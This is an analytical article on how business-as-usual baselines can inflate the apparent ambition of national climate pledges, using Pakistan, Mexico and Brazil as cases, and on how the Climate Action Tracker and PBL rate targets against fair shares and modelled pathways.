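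Press coverage went further than the paper. FinChannel, a news site, reported that the pledges of "many countries" essentially require no departure from business as usual, and quoted Crespo Cuaresma as saying that Indonesia, Iran and Turkey were probably overstating their forecasts to make their plans look more effective. The paper contains no count of such pledges. It presents the three countries as selected examples and leaves a fuller comparison to later research, so it can't show how common the problem is.

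The model assumes that policy and technology will keep following past trends, so its baseline includes some climate policy. A no-policy baseline should therefore be somewhat higher, even if no one has inflated it. The economists compared their figures for Mexico with its official baseline, which assumes no climate policy, and found that most of the difference came from energy production, where policy could plausibly matter. A gap of more than 50% by 2030 is harder to explain by different policy assumptions, though not impossible.

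Leaving out land use is a bigger problem for some countries than for others. Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma note that land-use pledges make up about a quarter of all the emission cuts in NDCs. They scaled each official baseline to match their own data in the baseline's starting year, so they are comparing growth rates. If an official baseline includes forests and peat, as Indonesia's does, its growth rate covers a different mix of emissions from the model's.

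The margins of error are still wide. For China's energy sector in 2050, the median forecast is 7.1 Gt, and the model gives a 68% chance that the true figure lies between 3.8 and 13.0 Gt. The economists call these margins a lower bound because they assume a single path for income and population. They also tested the model's forecasts only four years ahead. They chose the final version partly because its results for some key countries were closer to earlier projections, so the model is slightly less independent of other people's forecasts than it seems.

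### Pakistan's forecast of a boom

A reader can check some baselines without a statistical model. In its 2021 NDC, Pakistan projected BAU emissions of 1,603 Mt in 2030, 227% above the 2018 level, implying that it emitted about 490 Mt in 2018. It pledged unconditionally to emit 15% less than BAU, which would allow 1,363 Mt, or 2.8 times the 2018 level. With foreign support, it would emit 50% less than BAU, or about 800 Mt, which is still 1.6 times the 2018 level.

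Climate Analytics' *What is Pakistan's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?* reports that Pakistan's 2021 baseline assumed economic growth of 9% a year, far above both the country's past record and other forecasts. Jinnah Institute's *Looking Ahead at 2025* traces the baseline figure of about 1,600 Mt to the first NDC, in 2016, when Pakistan expected a boom from the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, a programme of Chinese-backed power stations, roads and ports. The 2021 baseline therefore essentially reused a five-year-old forecast.

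Pakistan's emissions have grown much more slowly than its official BAU projected. According to Enerdata's *Pakistan's new NDC targets 50% cut in GHG emissions by 2035*, they rose from 405 Mt in 2015 to about 525 Mt in 2023, or 3.3% a year. If they keep growing at that rate, they will reach about 660 Mt in 2030, well below even the conditional target. To reach the official BAU, they would have to grow by 17% a year from 2023.

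Pakistan's next NDC, released in September 2025, raised the baseline again. Enerdata gives a BAU of 2,559 Mt in 2035. The unconditional cut is now 17%, which allows emissions of 2,124 Mt. The full 50% cut, which depends on $566 billion of foreign finance among other things, allows 1,280 Mt. The *2035 NDC Assessment* (2026) from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability puts these targets at 310% and 147% above the 2023 level and rates the new NDC less ambitious than the old one.

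The percentage had risen by two points, but the unconditional target had risen by more than 700 Mt. The new baseline also matches the old 2030 figure extended at almost 10% a year, roughly the growth rate in the original forecast. These totals show no sign of an adjustment for the eight years in which emissions had grown a third as fast.

Pakistan had a respectable reason for its first forecast. It emits only about 2 tonnes per person a year, against a world average of 6.7 tonnes in Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma's data for 2018, and a government trying to bring electricity and jobs to a poor population will plan for growth. It could hardly base its climate pledge on 4% growth when its economic plan was for 9%. Pakistan might also be entitled on equity grounds to far more emissions than it produces now, but that doesn't make 2,559 Mt a likely outcome. By 2025 the government had plenty of evidence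 that the old forecast was wrong.

### Mexico's revised baseline and the court case

A government can also change a baseline after making a pledge. Mexico promised in 2015 to emit 22% less than BAU in 2030, or 36% less with foreign support. On 30 December 2020, it submitted an update with the same percentages, but the BAU baseline had risen by almost 2%, according to the *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* from Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates countries' pledges.

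The Government of Mexico's *Nationally Determined Contributions 2020 Update* (2020) put the new BAU at 991 Mt, which means the old one was about 973 Mt. A 22% cut allows emissions of 759 Mt under the old baseline and 773 Mt under the new one, so the revision allows Mexico to emit 14 Mt more with the same percentage cut.

Greenpeace sued in March 2021, arguing that the update would allow an extra 14 Mt of emissions and had dropped earlier commitments, including one to peak emissions in 2026. Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Instituto Nacional de Ecología y Cambio Climático and Others* records three rulings. A judge ruled against Greenpeace on 14 July. On 21 September, an appeal court unaware of this ruling suspended the 2020 NDC as regressive and temporarily reinstated the 2015 commitments. On 15 December 2022, the same appeal court dismissed the case, finding too little evidence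 that the update was regressive or that Mexico could emit 14 Mt more.

People still cite the case as a victory. Climate Action Tracker's *Mexico*, for instance, says a judge revoked the 2020 NDC but leaves out the later dismissal. The suspension shows that a court was willing to treat a higher baseline as a weaker pledge, but the suspension was temporary and Greenpeace eventually lost.

Mexico's NDC did not state how much of the cut would come from land use, which helps explain the court's doubts about the evidence. When the Climate Action Tracker first assessed the update, it assumed that forests would absorb as many tonnes as in the original plan, and found that the rest of the economy could emit 774 Mt instead of 763 Mt. It added that if forests contributed the same percentage as before, the target would not have changed.

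Later calculations by the Climate Action Tracker, which also used newer conversion factors for methane and other gases, put the original target at 757 Mt and the 2020 version at 882–954 Mt. The original plan assumed forests would absorb 14 Mt, but the new baseline listed 158 Mt of absorption. If the 773 Mt target is a limit on net emissions, and land use emits 49 Mt and absorbs 158 Mt as in the baseline, all other sectors can emit 882 Mt. The change in the BAU total, over which Greenpeace went to court, was therefore small compared with the uncertainty about how to count absorption by forests.

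Mexico also had a plausible reason to revise its baseline. Climate Action Tracker (2020) noted that the country had been reporting past emissions above the levels in the 2016 baseline. The new baseline was lower for transport, power, oil and gas, and higher for agriculture, industry and waste, which looks more like a recalculation than a uniform inflation of the total. But the government did not have to keep the same percentage cut when it corrected the baseline. It could have raised the cut from 22% to 23.4% and left the target at 759 Mt.

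Mexico submitted another NDC in November 2022, a month before the court dismissed the case. In it, Mexico promised a 30% cut from its own resources, a further 5% through cooperation already agreed, and 40% with more support. The Climate Action Tracker estimates that the 30% cut allows emissions of 803–874 Mt outside land use, more than the 757 Mt under the original 22% cut.

### Brazil's revised past

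Base-year targets can have this problem too, even though they refer to emissions that have already happened, because governments revise their estimates of past emissions. *Brazilian NDC with corrected targets for 2025 and 2030* (2023), by the Brazilian think tank Instituto Talanoa, lists the values Brazil has used for its 2005 emissions. The table combines these values with the cuts promised for 2030.

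| NDC | Emissions in 2005 (Gt) | Promised cut by 2030 | Allowed in 2030 (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.10 | 43% | 1.20 |
| 2020 | 2.84 | 43% | 1.62 |
| 2022 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 |
| 2023 | 2.56 | 53.1% | 1.20 |

In December 2020, Brazil confirmed its old percentage cuts but left out the limits in tonnes that its first NDC had given. With the new figure for 2005 emissions, the same 43% cut allowed over 400 Mt more emissions in 2030. The next update promised to halve emissions, but The Brazilian Report pointed out that this still allowed more than the original pledge. In November 2023, a new government restored the original limits of 1.32 Gt in 2025 and 1.20 Gt in 2030. The cut for 2030 is now officially 53.1%, ten percentage points more than in 2015. Talanoa notes that none of the increase comes from greater effort.

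The new data were legitimate. Greenpeace criticised the 2020 pledge but attributed the higher figure for 2005 to better methods of estimating emissions from land use. The problem was that the government let its 2030 limit rise in proportion to that figure. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* objected that the estimates of the past had changed but the outlook had not. That is slightly too strong, since a method that gives higher emissions from forest clearing in 2005 will probably do the same for 2030. Some increase in the limit might therefore have been fair. But 2005 was a year of heavy deforestation, and a proportional increase assumes that the correction will be as large, in percentage terms, in a year when Brazil was supposed to have ended illegal clearing in the Amazon.

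Six young activists sued in April 2021. They called the change a "pedalada", Brazilian slang for an accounting trick, and asked the court to annul the NDC. In May, the court refused an urgent injunction. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Six Youths v. Minister of Environment and Others*, the court reasoned that the NDC could not count as less ambitious because it also included a goal of carbon neutrality. This reasoning is weak, because a distant goal that depended on foreign money does not offset 400 Mt of extra emissions in 2030.

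The court never decided the main question. The Climate Litigation Database's *Six Youths v. Minister of Environment and Others* reports that the government settled with the activists on 30 November 2023, after restoring the original limits, and promised to set its next target openly and with broad participation. The court ratified the agreement in June 2024, and the case closed that September. So neither the Mexican nor the Brazilian case produced a lasting ruling against governments loosening their targets by revising a baseline.

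### Remedies

Freezing the baseline would have prevented the changes in Mexico and Brazil, but it would not have helped in Pakistan, where the government kept an old forecast for too long.

Publishing the assumptions behind a baseline lets outsiders correct the forecast themselves. Pakistan's original baseline implies that emissions grow by about 9.6% a year when the economy grows by 9%. If the economy instead grew by 4.5% a year and the ratio between the two growth rates stayed the same, emissions would grow by 4.8% a year and reach about 820 Mt in 2030, roughly half the official figure. Critics could not make this rough correction without knowing the growth assumption. Mexico's 2020 update made outside checks harder because it dropped the original breakdown of how much each sector would contribute to the cut.

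Crespo Cuaresma has suggested an independent scientific watchdog. If outsiders prepared the baselines, governments could not inflate them, but they would probably object to foreigners forecasting their economic growth.

The simplest remedy is to state the target in tonnes. South Korea's first pledge was to emit 37% less in 2030 than a BAU of 851 Mt, which allowed 536 Mt. In December 2020, the government replaced it with a cut of 24.4% from the 2017 level of 709 Mt, which allowed the same 536 Mt even though the percentage was a third smaller. Revising a forecast could no longer change the target, and the next change was easy to see. In late 2021, South Korea promised to emit 40% less than in 2018, or about 437 Mt, almost 100 Mt less than the previous target allowed.

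Mexico's NDC of November 2025 similarly sets a limit of 364–404 Mt in 2035, or 332–363 Mt with foreign support. WRI's *Mexico Announces Strong New Climate Commitment* (2025) called this the country's first absolute cap on emissions, and Center for Global Sustainability (2026) welcomed the end of targets set as cuts from "a highly uncertain BAU baseline". But the limit is on net emissions, so the amount the rest of the economy can emit still depends on how much carbon forests are assumed to absorb. The Climate Action Tracker estimates that the rest of the economy could emit between 506 and 592 Mt under the unconditional target.

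Brazil has partly gone back to stating its targets as percentages. Climate Action Tracker reports that the country's 2035 target is a cut of 59–67% from 2005 levels, though the NDC also gives the equivalent in tonnes, 850–1,050 Mt. If the estimate of 2005 emissions changes again, the government will have to choose which of the two to keep.

With an absolute target, the government bears the risk of a wrong forecast. If the economy grows faster than expected, the country has to cut emissions more, which gives poor countries good reason to be wary of such targets. An absolute target can also become harder to meet if statisticians get better data and find that the country emits more than they thought. And a target in tonnes can still be set above what the country would emit anyway, as Russia's was under Kyoto. An absolute target stops a government from changing the target by revising the baseline,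 but analysts still need a baseline of their own to estimate how large a cut the target requires.

### How old forecasts turned out

When an official baseline differs from an independent one, the difference alone doesn't show which is wrong. Past forecasts help because they show how large an error to expect even from forecasters who have no reason to make a pledge look ambitious.

The US Energy Information Administration publishes a projection of American emissions nearly every year, and its reference case is a current-policies projection. Successive editions gave very different figures for carbon dioxide from energy in 2020. The table compares them with a target of 5.0 Gt, 17% below the 2005 level. This target is only an illustration, because the United States' 17% Copenhagen pledge covered all greenhouse gases.

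| Year of issue | Projection for 2020 (Gt) | Cut needed to reach 5.0 Gt |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 7.1 | 30% |
| 2007 | 6.9 | 28% |
| 2008 | 6.4 | 22% |
| 2009 | 6.0 | 17% |

The cut that the same target appeared to require shrank by almost half in three years. Actual emissions were about 5.1 Gt in 2019 and 4.6 Gt in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. The country had therefore almost reached the target before the pandemic, although Congress never passed the national emissions-trading law meant to meet it.

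Only part of the difference is forecast error. The 2008 edition was the first to include a major energy law of December 2007, which tightened fuel economy standards for cars, and later governments added further rules. The forecasters also failed to foresee a deep recession and the surge in cheap shale gas that displaced coal in power stations. To separate these causes, an analyst can rerun the old model with actual economic growth and fuel prices. The remaining gap is due to policy, technology or faults in the model, which are hard to separate this way.

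Forecasters have been especially bad at predicting solar power. In its 2010 outlook, the International Energy Agency expected the world to have about 180 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. The world passed that figure in early 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had more than ten times as much. The agency and its American counterpart also underestimated wind power, but by less. Part of the growth came from new subsidies, and the scenarios are usually defended on the grounds that they hold policy constant and are not predictions. But the agency also expected costs to fall much more slowly than they did, and a baseline taken from its scenario includes that error.

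If a forecaster underestimates clean energy, the baseline will be too high and pledges will look deeper than they are. Baselines can also be too low. In the early 2000s, forecasters underestimated how much coal China was about to burn, so a pledge measured against their projections would have looked shallower than it was.

The same check works on official baselines. Linear interpolation between the published 2020 and 2025 figures in Mexico's 2020 baseline gives about 820 Mt for 2023, excluding land use. The Climate Action Tracker's figures imply actual emissions of about 735 Mt, some 10% lower. Because the baseline assumes no climate policy, Mexico can attribute the difference to its policies, while a critic can attribute it to slow growth and the pandemic. Pakistan's gap is too large to leave much room for that disagreement.

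### Is RCP8.5 business as usual?

The best-known dispute of this kind is about a global scenario, RCP8.5. It is one of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2010 so that their models could use the same inputs. The number refers to the extra heating of the planet in 2100, measured in watts per square metre, which leads to warming of 4 to 5°C in typical models. Its developers described it as a scenario of comparatively high emissions without climate policy, but many later studies of climate damage simply called it "business as usual".

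In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to treating the RCP8.5 scenario as business as usual in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, a comment in *Nature*. They argued that RCP8.5 was always meant to be an unlikely high case. It required coal use to increase fivefold by 2100, while actual coal use had levelled off and clean energy was getting cheaper. They thought current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming.

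In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) found that total CO2 emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of RCP8.5, a closer match than any other pathway. They argued that RCP8.5 was still the best match for emissions through 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that this match depended on land-use emissions, which are very uncertain, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the scenario.

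The reply is persuasive. The four pathways differ little in their first 15 years, so a close match over that period is weak evidence about the rest of the century, and the implausible growth in coal comes later. RCP8.5 can still be useful as a stress test of the climate system, whether for studying a very warm world or for allowing for the chance that soils and permafrost will release more carbon than expected. It is not a forecast of what governments and companies will do.

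Support for RCP8.5 has since weakened further. ScenarioMIP, the project that designs emissions pathways for climate models, has given the newest generation of models a high scenario with lower emissions than RCP8.5. Its designers judged emissions as high as RCP8.5's to be implausible, given the falling cost of renewables, the spread of climate policy and recent trends.

RCP8.5 looks too high as a baseline today partly because of climate policy, so it may have been more reasonable as a no-policy scenario in 2010 than it is as a current-policies projection now. Even in 2010 it was at the top of the range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2014 that scenarios without further efforts to cut emissions fell between RCP8.5 and the next pathway down, RCP6.0. RCP8.5 was never the most likely outcome, but an analyst who measures the Paris pledges from it alone treats it as what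 would have happened without them.

### When the error is larger than the cut

Small errors in a baseline's growth rate compound over the life of a pledge. Suppose a government projects that emissions would grow by 4% a year without its pledge, but they would have grown more slowly. The table shows how far below the baseline emissions would end up without any effort.

| Actual growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
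|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 2% a year | 9% | 18% | 25% |
| 1% a year | 14% | 25% | 36% |

A pledge to emit 15% less than BAU in 15 years requires almost no reduction if the forecast of annual growth is one percentage point too high. If the forecast is two points too high, the same 15% pledge requires none even over ten years. Official growth forecasts often miss by a point or more, as Blank and colleagues noted, though errors in single years partly cancel over a longer period. A forecast that is too low makes the pledge more demanding. If emissions would have grown by 5% a year rather than the forecast 4%, meeting the pledge means cutting them to 26% below what they would have been.

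A single baseline doesn't show any of this, so careful analysts use several. They can then work out how fast emissions would have to grow before the pledge required anything, and judge whether anyone expects growth that fast. Pakistan's unconditional target of 1,363 Mt would require something only if emissions grew by more than 14% a year from 2023 to 2030. They had been growing by about 3%, so the target is undemanding under any credible forecast.

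Most pledges would require a cut against some baselines in the range and nothing against others. If China promised to limit its energy-sector emissions to 5 Gt in 2050, that would be a 29% cut from Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma's median, a 62% cut from the top of their 68% range, and no cut from the bottom. Reporting only the 29% would give a false impression of precision.

A range can also be too narrow when its models share a mistaken assumption, such as too high a price for solar panels. The models will then all be wrong in the same direction, and adding more that share the assumption only makes the error look better supported. Even a range that misses the outcome can show that a target is slack, as the forecasts of Russia's Kyoto surplus did. Mexico's revision is harder to judge because it raised the baseline by less than 2%, and no forecast of emissions ten years ahead is accurate enough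 to show whether the old or the new figure was closer to the truth.

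## Ratings against climate goals and fair shares: the Climate Action Tracker

Analysts who distrust forecasts of a country's emissions can instead compare its pledge with a climate goal. The Climate Action Tracker (CAT), which has rated governments' targets since 2009, does this. Its ratings mainly measure whether a target is adequate and fair, and they reveal little about how far it would cut emissions below business as usual. Suppose two countries each pledge to emit 80 Mt, and the CAT's benchmark for both is 90 Mt. Without a pledge, one would have emitted 120 Mt and the other 75 Mt. Both targets meet the benchmark, but only the first country has to emit less than it would have without a pledge.

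### Why the tracker avoids baselines

*Equity and Ambition* (Wong, 2024), a presentation on the CAT's method, compares two ways of dividing the work of limiting warming to 1.5°C among countries. One shares out the burden, which is the gap between a no-action baseline and a 1.5°C pathway. The other shares out the emissions space, which is everything countries have already emitted plus what the pathway still allows. Wong's two criticisms of the first method are that suitable baseline scenarios are scarce and that the baselines for individual countries are themselves inequitable.

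A baseline can favour high emitters. For example, two countries might have the same population but BAU emissions of 200 Mt and 50 Mt. If both must halve their emissions relative to BAU, the first may emit 100 Mt and the second 25 Mt, so the first may still emit four times as much.

The CAT still relies partly on baselines. Its fairness benchmarks draw on published studies, many of which define a country's share as a cut below a reference scenario. The Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) also lists "SSP2 RCP85" as the baseline for its own fair-share calculations. The label combines SSP2, a middle-of-the-road future for population and income, with RCP8.5, which Hausfather and Peters had criticised as a baseline a year earlier.

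In a burden-sharing calculation, a baseline that is too high doesn't make every country's task easier. The basic formula is

allowance = country's baseline − country's share of the burden × (world baseline − world pathway)

Suppose the world's baseline emissions are 60 Gt and the pathway allows 30 Gt. A poor country and a rich one each have a baseline of 6 Gt. The poor country must make 5% of the global cut and the rich one 20%, so the poor country may emit 4.5 Gt and the rich one nothing. If every baseline is 20% higher, the poor country's allowance rises to 5.1 Gt and the rich country's falls to −1.2 Gt. The world total is still 30 Gt, but the inflated baselines have shifted some of the effort from the poor country to the rich one.

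### Two yardsticks

The CAT measures countries against a fair-share range and a "modelled domestic pathway". To build the fair-share range, it collects estimates from dozens of studies of what each country ought to contribute, and sorts them into seven categories. Some categories assign more to countries with high past emissions, and others to countries with high incomes. Some allot the same emissions to each person, either per year or added up over history. The remaining categories combine these principles, equalise costs as a share of national output, or let countries take on stricter duties in stages.

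Each category gets equal weight, however many studies it contains. The CAT then discards the top and bottom 5% of the weighted estimates and keeps the rest as the country's fair-share range. These ranges can be very wide. The Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort*, which describes the method used until August 2021, gives an illustrative 2030 range for Singapore that runs from roughly the country's emissions in 2000 to below zero. A negative allowance means a country must pay for cuts elsewhere to make up for whatever it still emits.

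If every government chose the most generous end of its own range, the total would be far too high. The CAT therefore looks for a relative position that would meet the goal if every country adopted it:

threshold = lowest fair level + p × (highest fair level − lowest fair level)

Each country's threshold is a fraction p of the way up its fair-share range, and p is the same for all countries. Suppose the world has two countries, with fair-share ranges of 20–100 Mt and 10–50 Mt, and a 1.5°C pathway allows 66 Mt in total. With p at 0.3, the thresholds are 44 Mt and 22 Mt, which add up to 66 Mt. If a 2°C pathway allows 90 Mt, p rises to 0.5 and the thresholds rise to 60 Mt and 30 Mt.

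A modelled domestic pathway is one country's part of a cost-effective global pathway. The 2021 method started from 414 scenarios that modellers had produced for an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report on 1.5°C. The CAT removed those that relied too heavily on planting forests or on burning plants for energy and burying the carbon. The scenarios cover only five world regions, so the CAT divided each region's emissions among its countries. For most sectors, it assumed that emissions per unit of output would converge from each country's 2015 level to the regional level by 2100. For farming, it kept each country's 2015 share. The CAT then used the median result for each level of warming as the threshold.

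These pathways can be too lenient on rich countries. The CAT acknowledges that the models keep fossil fuels in use for longer than more detailed studies find necessary, and so underestimate how quickly developed countries could reach net zero.

### From components to a single rating

The Climate Action Tracker (CAT)'s current method, described in its *CAT rating methodology*, has up to four components. The tests differ somewhat for richer and poorer countries because the CAT expects richer countries to pay for some of the emissions cuts in poorer ones.

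| Component | Countries that should give support | Countries that need support |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | Expected emissions under current policies, against the domestic pathway | The same, against the fair share |
| Target for the country's own territory | Domestic part of the NDC, against the domestic pathway | Conditional NDC, or the unconditional one if there is no other, against the domestic pathway |
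| Fair-share target | Whole NDC, including any cuts abroad, against the fair share | Unconditional NDC, against the fair share |
| Climate finance | Money for cutting emissions in other countries | Usually not rated |

The 2021 method rates a country's policies against whichever benchmark is more lenient, on the principle that no country should have to do more than its fair share without help. The finance rating depends on how much a government gives, whether that amount is growing, what the government has promised for the future, and whether it has stopped funding fossil fuel projects abroad.

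Each target or policy rating falls into one of five categories. Each category corresponds to the warming expected if every country made a similar effort.

| Category | Warming if all countries did the same |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | In line with the 1.5°C limit |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2–3°C |
| Highly insufficient | 3–4°C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C |

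To reach an overall rating, the CAT first averages the ratings of the fair-share target and climate finance, if it has rated finance. It averages the result with the rating of the target for the country's own territory, and then averages that with the rating of policies. A country that falls between two categories gets the worse one.

The Climate Action Tracker's *China* page, for example, rates both the country's policies and its target Insufficient against its fair share. It rates the target Highly insufficient against the domestic pathway, and the CAT has not assessed China's finance. If the categories are numbered from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the two target ratings of 3 and 4 average 3.5, and averaging that with the 3 for policies gives 3.25. This is closer to Insufficient than to Highly insufficient, but the overall rating is Highly insufficient.

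The same arithmetic reproduces the overall ratings on the Climate Action Tracker's *Germany* and *EU* pages, and the ratings of the two countries the CAT used as examples in 2021.

| Country | Policies | Target against domestic pathway | Target against fair share | Finance | Average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 4 | 3 | – | 3.25 | 4 |
| EU | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 |
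| Japan (2021) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ethiopia (2021) | 1 | 4 | 1 | – | 1.75 | 2 |

Ordinary rounding would rate Germany Almost sufficient, one category above the EU, but under the rule both are rated Insufficient. The CAT defends the rule by arguing that governments have to act on all fronts. That is reasonable for a campaign to raise ambition, but someone comparing two countries should look at the components.

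### What changed in 2021

Until August 2021, the CAT rated only targets, and only against fair shares. It used six categories, including "role model" for a target stricter than the whole fair-share range. Targets that allowed emissions above the range were rated Highly or Critically insufficient, meaning that no published idea of fairness could justify them.

The Climate Action Tracker's *Redefining climate action* explains why the project changed this. Global emissions had kept rising since 2009 and used up much of the remaining carbon budget, which is how much the world can still emit within a temperature limit. Many studies found it fair for some countries to keep emitting at high levels, but the remaining budget was now too small for that. Kenya, Ethiopia and The Gambia, for example, had good fair-share ratings while their emissions grew. The CAT still regarded their targets as fair but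 wanted to show that they also needed to decarbonise, with richer countries paying.

Ethiopia's rating illustrates the new approach. The country is so poor and has emitted so little that the fair-share benchmark doesn't limit its emissions, but its conditional target was Highly insufficient against the domestic pathway. The difference between the two benchmarks shows how much of Ethiopia's emissions cuts other countries should fund. Japan, by contrast, had an almost sufficient target for its own territory but would have to pay for cuts abroad to make up its fair share.

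In 2021 the CAT also made its test for targets stricter. It had counted a target as compatible with 2, 3 or 4°C if the world would have an even chance of staying below that level, but it now requires a two-in-three chance. A country's rating could therefore get worse even if its government had changed nothing.

### Why forests are left out

The main ratings exclude emissions from land use and the carbon that forests absorb. These figures vary widely from year to year, and a fire, a drought or a change of government can release carbon that trees took decades to store. If the ratings included forests, a country could also appear to be making progress while its power stations and factories emitted as much as before.

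Because the ratings leave out forests and other land use, they ignore a large part of what some governments can do. Brazil could halt the clearing of the Amazon without improving its main rating. The CAT flags countries where land use matters a lot, and hopes to assess it in more detail eventually. Many governments set a single target that includes forests, so the CAT has to estimate how much of the target forests will account for. In Mexico's case, this estimate mattered more than the disputed change in the BAU baseline.

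### PBL's test of the G20

In their June 2026 report for PBL, Hooijschuur and colleagues ran a similar test on the members of the G20 group of large economies. Fourteen of them had an unconditional target for 2035. The United States was not one of the fourteen because its NDC is no longer active. Unlike the CAT, the researchers did not average the results across yardsticks.

Their easiest test was whether a target lies on or below a straight line from the country's 2030 target to its net-zero goal. Eight of the fourteen passed. Canada, Indonesia, Russia and Türkiye would have to speed up slightly after 2035, and China and India would have to speed up more. Hooijschuur and colleagues point out that this test is unsuitable for a country whose emissions have not yet peaked, and that neither the net-zero goal nor the line necessarily matches the emissions cuts needed globally.

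The test is also easier to pass for a country with a weak 2030 target. If the target is 100 Mt and the country plans to reach net zero in 2050, the line passes through 75 Mt in 2035. If the 2030 target is 120 Mt, the line passes through 90 Mt, so the country can set a 2035 target 15 Mt higher and still pass.

The other tests compare each target with global pathways divided among countries by cost or by one of three fairness rules. Under "ability to pay", countries with higher incomes per person make larger cuts. "Per capita convergence" starts from today's emissions and moves gradually towards equal emissions per person. "Equal cumulative per capita" also counts past emissions, so a country that has already emitted more than its share has less left.

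| How the researchers divided emissions | Targets in line with 1.5°C | Targets in line with a likely chance of staying below 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest global cost | 2 (EU, UK) | 7, with no data for Australia and the UK |
| Ability to pay | 0 | 5 |
| Per capita convergence | 2 (EU, UK) | 9 |
| Equal cumulative per capita | 3 (China, India, Türkiye) | 8 |

Only five of the fourteen countries match any 1.5°C allocation. Every country except Russia matches at least one 2°C allocation, but the world's pledges together still fall 14–15 Gt short of the same set of 2°C pathways in 2035.

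For example, two imaginary countries, North and South, have equal populations and may emit another 12 Gt between them. North has already emitted 30 Gt and South 6 Gt, so their all-time total will be 48 Gt, an equal share of which is 24 Gt each. Under equal cumulative emissions, South may therefore emit another 18 Gt, while North has already exceeded its share by 6 Gt. Per capita convergence ignores past emissions, and might give North 65% of the remaining 12 Gt, or 7.8 Gt, and South 4.2 Gt. If each government picks the rule it prefers, both can cite a respectable principle, but their claims of 7.8 Gt and 18 Gt add up to 25.8 Gt, more than twice what is available.

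### How a fair target can require nothing

PBL finds that China's and India's targets match a 1.5°C allocation but would allow more emissions than current policies would produce. Both findings depend on PBL's uncertain conversion of the targets into tonnes.

The two findings come from comparing the target with different numbers, the fair share and the projection. A country's fair share depends on its population and past emissions, while the projection depends on what its power stations, factories and vehicles are likely to emit in 2035. In China, renewable power is displacing coal and electric vehicles are reducing demand for oil, and the CAT sees the start of a decline in emissions. This lowers the projection but not the fair share. A target can therefore be above the projection and below the fair share, as with the hypothetical country that pledged 144 Mt with a projection of 140 Mt and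 a fair share of 150 Mt.

China has promised no more than it was already going to do, and under one reputable principle of fairness it doesn't have to do more. But neither fact makes its target adequate, because China, like India, misses the lowest-cost pathways even for 2°C. If the two governments are right about fairness, other countries have to pay for the difference or make deeper cuts at home.

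PBL's result is also compatible with the CAT's rating of China's target as Insufficient against its fair share, because the two use different tests. PBL checked whether the target matches at least one rule, while the CAT places it within a range built from seven kinds of rule and sets the 1.5°C threshold near the strict end. The CAT states that an Insufficient target may still be fair by some approaches. Such a target is too weak to meet the goal only if other countries choose equally convenient interpretations.

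### Objections to the ratings

**The result depends largely on which fairness rule is used.** Mark Dekker and colleagues made this point in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025, and Hooijschuur and colleagues, who include Dekker, accept it. In Hooijschuur's test, the EU passes for 1.5°C under one rule and fails under two. The result also depends on how a rule is applied. For equal cumulative emissions, analysts must decide when to start counting, how much weight to give old emissions, and by what year countries should have made up for past excess emissions.

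The starting date alone can change how much North and South may still emit. Suppose North emitted 20 of its 30 Gt before 1990 and South emitted 1 of its 6 Gt. If the count starts in 1990, the total to be shared is 10 + 5 + 12, or 27 Gt, and each country's share is 13.5 Gt. North then has 3.5 Gt left instead of a debt of 6 Gt, and South has 8.5 Gt left, less than half its earlier allowance. One argument for starting in 1990 is that governments could hardly claim ignorance about warming after that date. An argument for starting earlier is that North is still richer because of what it burned before then.

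The CAT includes every published approach to fair shares that it can use and gives the seven categories of approach equal weight. This prevents the analysts from picking a rule to suit a particular country, but equal weighting is also a choice. Past emissions count in several categories, while duties to future generations and the emissions from producing imported goods count in none, because the CAT has no figures for them. The thresholds could change if researchers published a new family of approaches.

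The same relative position can also reflect different principles of fairness in different countries. The generous end of one country's range may come from equal emissions per person, and another's from ability to pay. Two countries with the same rating are equally far along their own ranges, but they may not rate equally under any single principle.

**Starting from today's emissions favours high emitters.** Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues make this objection to common ways of assessing ambition, and it clearly applies to per capita convergence. Suppose North produces 80% of the two countries' emissions and has half the people. Halfway to convergence, it is allowed 65% of the total. If North had acted earlier and brought its share down to 70%, it would be allowed only 60%. Acting later therefore gives it another 5% of the world's allowed emissions. The modelled domestic pathways have a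 similar bias, because they start from each country's actual emissions per unit of output in 2015.

A pathway has to start from a country's current situation, since no government can close half its power stations overnight, and a target that nobody could meet gives little guidance on what to do first. This means rich countries can't make all their cuts at home immediately, but not that they owe less. Robiou du Pont and Dekker, in separate papers, suggest treating the gap between a country's fair share and its lowest-cost pathway as allowances to buy or sell under the trading rules in Article 6 of the Paris Agreement. The CAT makes a similar adjustment through its finance rating.

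Such a market would deliberately give some poor countries more allowances than they would use, which is how Kyoto's hot air arose, but the allowances would add up to a total chosen to meet the temperature goal. Russia's surplus came from a negotiated budget that was not tied to that goal, so selling it could raise emissions above what the goal allowed. A fair-share market would carry the same risk if each government could choose its own fairness rule.

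Averaging the component ratings hides conflicts between them. Ethiopia's Almost sufficient rating in 2021 combined two ratings in the best category with one in the second worst. The country was doing its fair share and needed a lot of foreign money, but a reader who saw only the overall rating might think it needed to improve everything a little. The CAT reduces this problem by publishing the components beside the overall rating and attaching no warming level to the average. PBL avoids it by publishing no overall rating, though this makes its results harder to summarise in a headline.

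None of these objections applies to the separate estimates on which the ratings depend. The CAT publishes a country's target in tonnes and its expected emissions under current policies. Anyone can subtract one from the other to see whether the target is slack, even though the rating does not use the difference.

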